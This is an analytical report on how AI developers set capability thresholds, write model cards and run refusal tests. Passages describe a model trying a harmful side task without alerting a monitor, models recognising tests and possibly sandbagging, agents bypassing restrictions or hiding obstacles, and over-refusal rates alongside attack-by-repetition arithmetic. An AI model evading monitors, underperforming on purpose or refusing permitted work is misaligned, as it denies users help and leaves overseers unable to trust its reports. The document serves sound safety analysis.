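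Anthropic was the first developer to apply stronger protections as a precaution, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but had made some progress on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not it had shown they were necessary, partly to practise using them before they were required.

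In testing, Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7, including on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tested it also reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had seen. Anthropic still could not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the ASL-3 Standard while it continued to investigate. It said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if the evidence allowed.

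The company also pointed out that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. The developer can stop testing a weak model once it fails the easy tests, but a strong model passes them and requires slower, more expensive work.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

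Anthropic warned that the classifiers it applied to Opus 4 as a precaution would inevitably block some legitimate work and require extra computing. It limited these drawbacks by initially aiming the classifiers only at biological weapons and by letting vetted organisations apply for exemptions. The drawbacks seem small compared with the harm that could follow from wrongly judging a model to be below the threshold, at least when the safeguards block such a narrow range of material.

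### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic called the problem it had run into with Opus 4 a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can tell whether it has crossed it. In biology, its models now passed the quick tests, so those tests could no longer support a claim of low risk, but passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either.

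Quick tests can show that a weak model is below the threshold, but they can't show that a strong one is above it, because they measure knowledge and reasoning, which are only part of what it takes to make a weapon. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory procedures is unlikely to be much use to a novice in a laboratory. If the model can answer them, the novice may still fail, through clumsiness or because the instructions leave out something that experienced people know from practice.

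A trial in a real laboratory tests more directly whether a model helps people, because researchers can compare the performance of people who have the model with that of people who don't. But Anthropic's results from such trials have been ambiguous, and the trials take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time they finish, so even a clear result would be about an older model.

A model can leave the baseline tier without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. This happens when it passes capability tests and its developer had been treating failure on those tests as evidence of safety. Anthropic regarded this as the right way to err, but complained that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. An "above" finding made this way proves little about whether the model is dangerous, but the rule is meant to protect the public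 while that is unknown.

### How a finding of "below" can be wrong

The most common worry is weak elicitation. Testers may give up too early, write poor prompts or deny the model a tool that an attacker would have. The score then reflects the testers' skill as much as the model's. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a leading developer can misjudge its own system.

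A low score can mislead if the model refused to attempt the task. On its hub, Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Haiku 5.5 had to carry out a harmful side task without alerting an automated monitor. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try. Its success rate might be higher if someone removed its tendency to refuse, which is why version 2.2 required tests on models without refusal training. A developer that publishes its model's weights has even more reason to test a modified version.

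Scores also depend on how attempts are counted, so two developers could report very different scores for equally capable models. Anthropic counted a Cybench challenge as solved if Haiku 4.5 managed it once in 30 tries, but the 36.6 per cent on software tasks was an average over single attempts. Counting any success suits an attacker who can try repeatedly and easily recognise success, while averaging single attempts suits an employer who wants dependable work.

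Even a correct finding that a model is below the threshold becomes less reliable with time, because users invent better prompts and scaffolding. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tried to allow for this with forecasts and some headroom, but conceded that the gains were very difficult to estimate.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted a passage about this in the Haiku 4.5 card. Anthropic had put the model in invented situations designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model's written reasoning contained many clear signs that it had recognised a test. Anthropic expected that the model often recognised tests without writing this down, and withheld the full results because it did not trust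 them to represent real behaviour.

Those experiments measured what Haiku 4.5 was inclined to do, and Anthropic did not use them to place it under ASL-2. They are not evidence that the model hid any knowledge of biology. But a model that can recognise a staged blackmail plot might also recognise a test of its weapons knowledge. If it deliberately did badly on that test, which researchers call sandbagging, its developer could wrongly conclude that it lacked the capability. Testing a version that never refuses would not necessarily expose sandbagging, because a model can give a wrong answer without refusing.

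Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. For the models discussed here, weak elicitation is the better documented problem. Models' ability to recognize tests may become the harder problem, because a developer can usually fix weak elicitation by spending more time and money.

### The models that remain

The tier once included nearly every model these companies released. The table shows where Anthropic and OpenAI have placed some of their models since then.

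| Model | Release | Developer's finding | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High in every tracked area | Baseline |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Below the weapons threshold | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | Added safeguards for High |
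| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Below the weapons and research thresholds | ASL-2 |
| GPT-5.6, all three models | 2026 | Treated as High in biology and cybersecurity | Added safeguards for High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as meeting CB-1 | Filters against help with weapons; broader ones for Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated as meeting CB-1 but not the next threshold | Same weapons filters as Opus 5; some cyber limits |

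All the table's findings that a model was below the threshold date from 2025. Small, cheap models used to be the obvious candidates for such a finding, but OpenAI treated even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic's smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, has also moved out of the tier, despite its low price and routine uses. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* gives the price as $0.10 per million input tokens for shorter prompts (a token is a word or part of one) and lists uses such as summarising and customer support. On four automated biology tests related to CB-1, Anthropic found that the model scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 or higher, though below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had released both of those models with the stronger biology protections, and it gave Haiku 5.5 the same ones.

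Anthropic used only automated tests, as it had for Haiku 4.5 a year earlier, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier. This is easier to defend for the newer model. Quick tests that wrongly suggest a model is dangerous give some users an unnecessary filter, whereas tests that wrongly suggest it is safe leave no filter in place when someone tries to build a weapon.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic added restrictions without needing a threshold. According to CNA, Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku model with built-in safeguards against a narrow set of high-risk requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes them as stricter than those on Haiku 4.5 but lighter than those on the company's more advanced models. They allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's safeguards but still block penetration testing (attacking a system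 to find its weaknesses). Security professionals can apply to have the limits relaxed.

With these safeguards off, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3 per cent of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 46.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6 per cent for Opus 5.5. In another test, which used known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Haiku 5.5 ran code of its own choosing in four of 410 attempts. An attacker able to make hundreds of attempts might need only one success.

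The lighter limits fit these results and suggest that Anthropic now adjusts its cybersecurity safeguards by degrees, whereas the old scheme had no level at which they would change. Anthropic still needs to measure each model well, but a small error would do less damage than if one finding decided whether a model got the extra protections. Developers can no longer use a model's low price or small size as a substitute for that measurement.

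## Model cards as a safety measure

When Anthropic announced Claude Haiku 4.5, it referred readers to the model's system card for its full reasoning about why ASL-2 was enough. Most developers publish such reasoning in these cards, along with what they have learned about a model's everyday faults. A card can reduce harm only by changing what people do. A developer may run tests it would otherwise skip, a customer may heed a warning, a researcher may catch a false claim, and a regulator may hold the company to what it wrote.

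### The original proposal

Model cards date from 2018, when most machine-learning models did one narrow job. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every model they release. The paper, written mostly by Google employees, was a response to systems whose faults came to light only after people had started using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such software made disproportionately many mistakes with darker-skinned women.

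"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly called on developers to report accuracy separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups. An average can hide failures, as can figures for one trait at a time. The paper illustrates this with a failed 1976 lawsuit over discrimination against Black women at General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factories.

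The proposed card had nine sections:

- model details: who made the model, when, which version it is and where to send questions
- intended use: what the model is for, and which uses are out of scope
- factors: the groups and conditions that might affect how well it works
- metrics: how the developer measures performance, and why it chose those measures
- evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on
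- training data: what it learned from
- quantitative analyses: results for each group and combination of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The section of a model card on out-of-scope uses draws on the warning labels on food and toys. One example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a notice that a model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would serve many readers, from engineers choosing a model to people harmed by one, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

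"Model Cards for Model Reporting" made two concessions to companies. It let developers keep proprietary training methods private, and it let them cut the section on training data to a bare minimum if full disclosure was impractical. Frontier developers have made full use of both concessions.

### From model cards to system cards

A chatbot combines a model with other parts, including standing instructions from the developer, filters, search tools and monitoring. A model card describes the model, while a system card is supposed to describe the whole system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and the system to a car, and credits Meta with formalising the idea of system cards. Meta has published 22 of them, many of which explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see.

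The difference between a model and the developer's own chatbot matters to businesses that build the model into their own products through an API, because they may not get every protection that the chatbot has. Much of Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 covers the model alone. According to Help Net Security, the company's safety tests left out the real-time checks and monitoring that run in its products.

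In practice, the names overlap. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" in its developer documentation. Google calls its documents model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose.

Model cards have also become longer than originally proposed. The joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and thezvi, who regularly reads the card for each new frontier model, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skipped parts of it. OpenAI's cards are much shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called one of them "stingy" and thought it revealed relatively little about the model.

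The contents of model cards have also changed. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares the original idea to a nutrition label and criticizes cards for now dealing mostly with safety tests, while the leading companies disclose little about how they build their models. The article attributes this to competition. The tradeoff is reasonable for readers worried about misuse, because test results are more useful to them than details of the model's design, but it is less good for buyers who want a quick answer.

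### Inside a current card

The card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which is not a below-threshold model, shares some topics with Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025). The 4.5 card covers safeguards, the model's behaviour as an agent (acting on its own, for example by running code), its alignment, its possible welfare, its tendency to cheat on tests and its potential to help make weapons.

Anthropic also publishes a summary of each card, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gives a fair idea of what a reader can learn.

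| Part | What Anthropic discloses | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Description and uses | Suited to high-volume work such as summarising and browsing; a link to the usage policy | Whether a planned use matches the intended ones |
| Training | Broad kinds of data, including some from users | Very little, because Anthropic names no sources and gives no amounts |
| Election integrity | 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, plus long conversations with a simulated user | Whether the model refuses too little or too much |
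| Harmful tasks for agents | 61 forbidden and 61 permitted coding requests; 112 harmful tasks on a computer | Whether the model resists misuse better than its predecessor |
| Hidden instructions | Results on a benchmark by a security company and two government institutes | How the model compares with other companies' models |
| Capability thresholds | Comparisons with other Claude models on automated tests | Whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from its own results |

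Sample sizes are among the most useful details, because readers need them to judge how far to trust a score. Haiku 5.5 handled all 300 harmful election requests safely. A model that failed one such request in 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out frequent failures but not occasional ones. In the coding test, Anthropic ran each of the 61 forbidden requests ten times, so the 610 answers cover only 61 ideas for misuse.

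Anthropic reports separate election-related test results for the model on its own through the API and for claude.ai, where the model follows the company's standing instructions. A business customer can therefore see which figure is closer to its own product.

In the summary, Anthropic splits the results by setting and by type of task but gives no figures for different groups of people, the breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most. An employer could not use the summary to find out whether Haiku 5.5 ranks some job applicants unfairly.

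### Making developers test

Model cards may encourage testing, because a developer who has to fill in a section on safety will notice if it has nothing to put there. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a paper about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), call filling in a card a natural pause point for developers to assess their safeguards. They cite earlier research in which filling in a card led developers to think more about ethics.

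Without prompting, developers often don't fill in parts of a model card. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a wide gap between the original proposal and the cards people wrote. The paper also introduced a tool that nudges data scientists to complete the neglected parts, especially the ethics section, and it improved documentation in a laboratory study. Better reflection and documentation are welcome, but they don't mean that developers have tested their models more.

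Model cards do not seem to force developers to run safety tests, since many cards report none. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and classed their treatment of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance measures. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60 per cent mentioned bias or uses to avoid, often only superficially. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, appeared in about 20 per cent. The paper states that several critical topics appeared in fewer than half of the cards, but interpretability is the only topic for which it gives a figure that low.

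About a third of the developers published a model card without any safety evaluation. Documentation across Hugging Face may well be worse, since Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe it as incomplete for more than half of the site's repositories. Frontier developers do far better, but their safety teams would presumably run tests even without a card to fill in, so it's hard to tell how much the card itself contributes.

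### Warning customers

There is better evidence that a model card can give developers a useful warning. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic used the card for Haiku 5.5 to identify remaining weaknesses in sensitive conversations, including those about self-harm and eating disorders, and to advise developers who use the API to add their own safeguards. A company building an app for teenagers could respond by adding a filter or choosing another model, which is close to the use intended in the 2018 proposal.

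Customers have to find a model card's warning before they can act on it, and inconsistent section names make this harder. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across 100 cards, including 97 for usage information alone, so someone comparing two models can't simply look under the same heading in each. About 40 per cent of the cards had nothing on out-of-scope uses.

Customers seem to notice whether a model has a decent card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards. It also tested adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate increase in downloads. That gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, but it is weak evidence about safety. A frank warning should deter some people, so higher downloads can't show that anyone avoided an unsuitable model.

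### Letting outsiders check

When a model card makes precise claims, people can show that they are wrong, and developers do correct their cards. Anthropic first stated that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. In the changelog of its *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), it acknowledged also training on public test questions, though the reported scores came from a separate set. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 System Card* (2026) needed corrections two days after publication, including to figures labeled with the wrong model. Anthropic may have found these mistakes itself, but a vaguer card would not have contained claims specific enough to be shown wrong.

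Critics object that outsiders cannot reproduce most of the results. Anthropic has, however, released its test of political even-handedness, a set of 1,350 pairs of requests that anyone can run on a Claude model or a competitor's. Tests that use harmful requests are harder to share, because a published set might end up in training data, and models would then do well on it without being any safer.

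In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults in each other's models. But this was a pilot, and each company used its own tests rather than repeating those in the other's model cards.

A more serious problem is that developers choose what to report. Anthropic's earlier model cards included the full results of its blackmail and murder scenarios, as the passage Willison quoted shows. Anthropic withheld those results for Haiku 4.5, so readers could no longer follow them from model to model. The company gave a respectable reason for its decision, but a developer with a worse reason could leave out a test without comment, and readers would never know it had been run.

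Stanford researchers created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much companies withhold. It scores developers of foundation models, which are large models that others build on, against 100 indicators.

| Edition | Developers | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers found | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the developers | 58 |
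| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven developers; the researchers prepared the other six | 40 |

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM a score of 95 and xAI and Midjourney scores of 14. Stanford HAI announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Transparency probably is declining, but the fall in the average score from 58 exaggerates the decline, because the team had changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI among the six companies whose reports the researchers had to prepare themselves.

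The index covers much more than safety. For example, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains that one indicator in the first two editions was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data work. In 2025 the widest gaps were in the "upstream" part, which concerns how a company builds its model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies that sell to other businesses averaged about five times as many points in this part as the other nine. This may be because business customers ask more questions.

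Mamirov and colleagues got a very different result for xAI. Besides examining the 100 cards, they scored public documentation for 50 models. Their software searched the web for material on each topic, and three language models then voted on whether it was detailed, superficial or absent. The process cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most developers scored below 60.

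xAI is therefore near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other. The Stanford team assessed an older model, Grok 3, but the main reason is probably what each group counted. The Atlas gives 45 per cent of its marks for safety evaluation and severe risks, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack. A company can evidently be fairly open about its safety tests while disclosing little about its data.

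The Atlas also shows that developers neglect deception, hallucination (stating false information as fact) and child safety most. Each topic carries four marks per model, so 200 marks were available for each across the 50 models. The models lost 148 marks (74 per cent) on deception, 124 (62 per cent) on hallucination and 116 (58 per cent) on child safety.

These scores call for some caution because they reward completeness, so a detailed false statement would earn as much as a true one. The weights are also debatable, since red-teaming results are worth one mark and the model's architecture is worth four. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of subsections, referring to 23 but listing 36 in its table of weights.

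### A record for regulators

A dated model card records what a company claimed about a model at release. For the largest models, California's law gives such statements legal force. A regulator also needs to compare successive cards to tell whether a company's models are getting safer.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, shows how easily category changes can prevent comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories and renamed "violence" as "gore". It pointed out both changes and put an asterisk next to categories, such as gore, whose scores had moved significantly since the previous model. A careful reader can still track most categories across models, but can no longer track harassment separately.

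Mamirov and colleagues complain that developers also tend to leave old documentation in place after they change a model. To deal with this, Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest giving each known safety hazard an identification number, as the security industry does with software flaws. A developer could then list in its model card which hazards it had fixed. This would work better for a jailbreak that the developer can close with an update than for a general weakness in conversations about self-harm, which the developer may never fix completely.

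### Late and missing cards

These benefits depend on the developer publishing a card. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. It said it waited because the release was experimental, though the public could already use the model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

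By OpenAI's reasoning, a developer could skip the model card for almost any below-threshold model. But such models can still do everyday harm, and because they are cheap, they may reach more people than the flagship does. OpenAI has not made this a general rule, since it published a card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

Missing cards are more common among image and video generators. Kale and colleagues looked for public cards for 14 popular generators and found none for five of them: Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma. Nine had cards, but only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported any evaluation concerning children or child sexual abuse material. The card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content in general, and the other six covered none of these subjects. Kale and colleagues caution that developers may have undocumented safeguards.

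The law partly explains the lack of reporting on child sexual abuse material in model cards. Deliberately generating it is a crime in the United States, even as a test, so developers either test for related but legal content or don't test at all. They could still describe those substitute tests, or disclose whether they removed abuse material from their training data.

### Could disclosure help offenders?

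A card that describes a model's safeguards helps careful buyers choose a well-protected model. Kale and colleagues point out that it also helps offenders choose a badly protected one. On this view, offenders can take a blank section on child safety as a sign that the model is badly protected.

A developer's published account of its safeguards against AI-generated abuse material may add little to what offenders already know. Offenders work together to get round safeguards, and most of this material comes from open-source models, which they can alter and test on their own computers. Law-abiding customers cannot legally try to produce the material to check whether the safeguards work, so the developer's account may be their only source of information. Withholding it would probably disadvantage these customers more than it would hinder offenders.

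The risk also depends on how much detail the developer discloses. A developer can say which harms it tested for and roughly how well the safeguards held, while withholding the prompts that got past them. Developers usually describe their safety mechanisms only in general terms. But general descriptions are hard to check, and Kale and colleagues warn that laws requiring disclosure without clear standards could produce statements too vague to mean much.

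### Cards and release decisions

No developer seems to have publicly attributed a delayed or cancelled release to its model card. This is unsurprising, because a card published on or after the day of release comes too late to delay or cancel the release.

The tests reported in a model card can affect how a developer releases its models. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, as part of a defensive cybersecurity programme, but still published a card that recorded this decision. The company intended to use the findings to decide how to release later Claude models and what safeguards to give them.

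A model card can prevent the release of an unsafe model only if the release depends on what the developer can truthfully write in the card. Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing child-safety safeguards is effective only if developers cannot release a model without those safeguards, and at present they can. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the internal Capability Report was the document that came closest to controlling release in this way.

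## Developers' own tests of refusal and misuse

The model card scores most relevant to everyday misuse come from refusal tests. A developer sends the model a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests and counts how often it helps or declines. The scores depend heavily on refusal training, which developers do in several ways.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its main training run, a model continues whatever text it receives, and may continue a request for malware as readily as a request for a recipe. To change this, developers have people or other AI models compare possible answers, then train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic used both human and AI feedback for Claude Haiku 4.5.

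Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model to make most of the judgements about harm. The model being trained first criticises and rewrites its own answers, and Anthropic trains it on the revised versions. It then writes pairs of answers, an AI model picks the one in each pair that better fits the written principles, and Anthropic trains it further on those choices. Anthropic can change a principle without paying people to read thousands more unpleasant answers, but if the judging model overlooks some kinds of harm, the trained model may overlook them too.

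OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI first shows the model the rules along with each request and keeps the answers that apply them well. It then trains the model on those answers without the rules in the prompt, so the model learns to recall the rules itself. This should help most with disguised requests, because the model has a chance to work out what the user really wants.

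Both methods can still limit a model to full help or flat refusal, which works badly when an answer could have both innocent and harmful uses. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions. Training now penalises unsafe content, more heavily the more dangerous it is, and otherwise rewards the model for being useful. A model asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix can name them and explain why, without describing how to produce toxic gas in quantity.

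This training makes harmful answers less likely but does not rule them out, so the developer has to measure how often the model still gives them.

### Two kinds of error

Developers usually have another AI model grade the answers, because people can't read thousands of them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on building safety into a model before the last stages of training, includes the instructions for its graders. The correct response is to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A response that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content counts as an answer.

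The grader counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and also withholds the harmful information, so a response that declines but gives the information anyway doesn't count. This scheme suits older refusal training better than safe completions, because a response that helps with the innocent part of a question and leaves out the rest without saying so neither clearly declines nor clearly withholds the information.

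These tests measure two error rates, how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Developers can easily lower one by raising the other, since a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, recommends measuring both error rates.

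Wrong refusals matter partly because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. If Claude Haiku 5.5 received a million requests on sensitive subjects, 1 per cent of them harmful, then at the rates Anthropic measured it would give 29 harmful answers and wrongly refuse about 8,100 harmless requests. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, would wrongly refuse about 30,200.

### Claude Haiku 5.5's scores

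Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5 covered weapons, extremism, surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed its lowest weapons threshold, but these tests concern the refusal training that every Claude model gets. Help Net Security reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.71 per cent of the harmful requests. Harmless responses can include safe, partial help as well as refusals.

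| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat requests wrongly refused | 3.05% | 0.82% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Permitted security requests assisted | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| Election conversations handled properly throughout, through the API | 93% | 99% |
| The same, on claude.ai | 87% | 98% |

The coding results are encouraging because both types of error fell together. If Anthropic had only made the model more cautious, the model would probably have refused more permitted requests.

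Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse about one in six malicious coding requests, a much higher failure rate than in chat. The two tests used different requests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Many coding requests are also hard to judge. For example, a tool that scans a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether its user is defending the network or attacking it.

Anthropic's larger models did not consistently do better than Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 per cent of the malicious coding requests and 79.5 per cent of the harmful computer tasks, both slightly lower than Haiku 5.5's rates. When Opus 5.5 fails to refuse, it could also do more damage, because it is much better at hacking. Refusal rates do not measure how useful the remaining answers would be to a criminal.

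Anthropic ran the chat tests with a near-final version of claude.ai's system prompt, but without its products' monitoring and real-time checks. It also left out the products' extra safeguards in most of the coding and computer tests. An attacker using the finished product might therefore succeed less often than in these tests.

A business that builds on the API might see more failures than the chat score suggests, because its product has no system prompt unless the business writes one. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. When Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 through the API without a system prompt, the model did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about weapons, but better in those about influence operations and surveillance.

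An overall score can also hide poor results on particular subjects. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 through the API on requests that could encourage disordered eating, such as how to hide skipped meals, 95.64 per cent of its responses were harmless. That is about one failure in 23, compared with one in 345 for Haiku 5.5 across all subjects. The models and settings differ, but a parent choosing an app for a teenager would care far more about the failure rate on a subject like disordered eating than about the overall rate.

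OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models below its High threshold, reports similar tests. OpenAI used an automated grader to check whether the models produced unsafe content and whether they refused harmless requests. It also added a harder set of harmful requests to the standard one. OpenAI wrote its own requests and grading rules, so a higher score than Anthropic's would not mean that its models were safer.

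OpenAI has since extended its tests to harm that no user asked for. Its *How we measure alignment* describes tests, included in the GPT-6.2 system cards, of whether a model working as an agent bypasses restrictions, hides obstacles from the user or takes destructive actions. Refusal training does not address all of these behaviors, because the original task may be harmless.

### Anthropic's doubts about refusal rates

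On 13 November 2026, six weeks after releasing Haiku 5.5, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, a critique of tests like these. It points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The post bases its recommendations on the company's experience, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong with a test than of how often this happens.

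One criticism of these tests is that refusal is often the wrong thing to measure. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on a refusal test but fail the people who most needed help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Anthropic wants developers to define a good response before testing, with help from specialists such as psychologists and biologists. In biology and cybersecurity, a good response usually helps with the legitimate purpose but withholds the practical details that would enable harm.

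Anthropic's other main complaint is about single-message tests. Business Standard describes its example, in which a user who wants help with a romance scam gradually presents the request as finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but together they suggest that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. A test that scored each question separately could miss this.

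The company therefore recommends simulated conversations, in which one AI model plays the user and reacts to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can take a different course each time. A grader then reviews the whole exchange and fails the model if it responded badly at any point. This is stricter than grading each response separately. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of responding badly to each message, independently, it would fail about 4.9 per cent of five-message conversations (1 − 0.99⁵).

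In Anthropic's election tests of Haiku 5.5, a model played the user, following instructions from the company's policy experts. This method gets closer to how people misuse chatbots, but the simulated user's skill is limited by the model and the instructions.

AI graders also make errors. They may overlook harmful information, give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, or pass a dangerous answer because it contains a warning. Anthropic recommends checking their verdicts against those of human experts. This matters especially when failures are rare, because a grader that wrongly marked just 0.3 per cent of harmless answers as harmful could give a model that never failed a failure rate like Haiku 5.5's. A grader that missed half of the harmful answers would cut the measured rate to half the true one.

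A high score can also be misleading, because a model may recognise questions that leaked into its training data or learn to show superficial signs of caution if the grader rewards them. Anthropic recommends that developers use new and varied questions and publish their test settings and statistical uncertainty, since even the order of multiple-choice answers can change a result.

The post distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. The comparison between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 is observational. The newer model differs in many ways, including general ability, so better refusal training did not necessarily cause the rise from 66.6 to 84.3 per cent. To test this, Anthropic would have to compare two versions that differed only in refusal training.

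Testing can itself be dangerous because developers often switch off safeguards to see what the model does without them. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed that access. Some of the more realistic tests of agents are therefore the hardest to run safely.

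### Do the scores predict real behaviour?

OpenAI has some evidence on whether test results predict behaviour in real use, though it comes from tests of misaligned behaviour, not misuse. Models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. However, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they recognised a test.

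If the same holds for refusals, a developer can use a fixed test to tell which of two models is safer without knowing how often either will fail in practice. That would make the improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 more trustworthy than the 99.71 per cent figure. But most users in OpenAI's comparison were presumably not trying to make a model fail, as someone misusing it would be.

OpenAI also takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. This tests each model on the same requests, which are as varied as those of real users. When the work involves software tools, though, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies can reveal that the conversation is a test.

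### When someone keeps trying

At a harmless response rate of 99.71 per cent, a million harmful requests like those in the test would produce about 2,900 harmful answers. That is a good result for a developer trying to make misuse less common, because the model would respond harmlessly to the rest.

A person who needs only one harmful answer can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 0.29 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 44 per cent (1 − 0.9971²⁰⁰). It would pass 50 per cent at 239 attempts and reach 95 per cent at about 1,030. A person could make 200 attempts by hand in a few evenings, or in minutes with a program.

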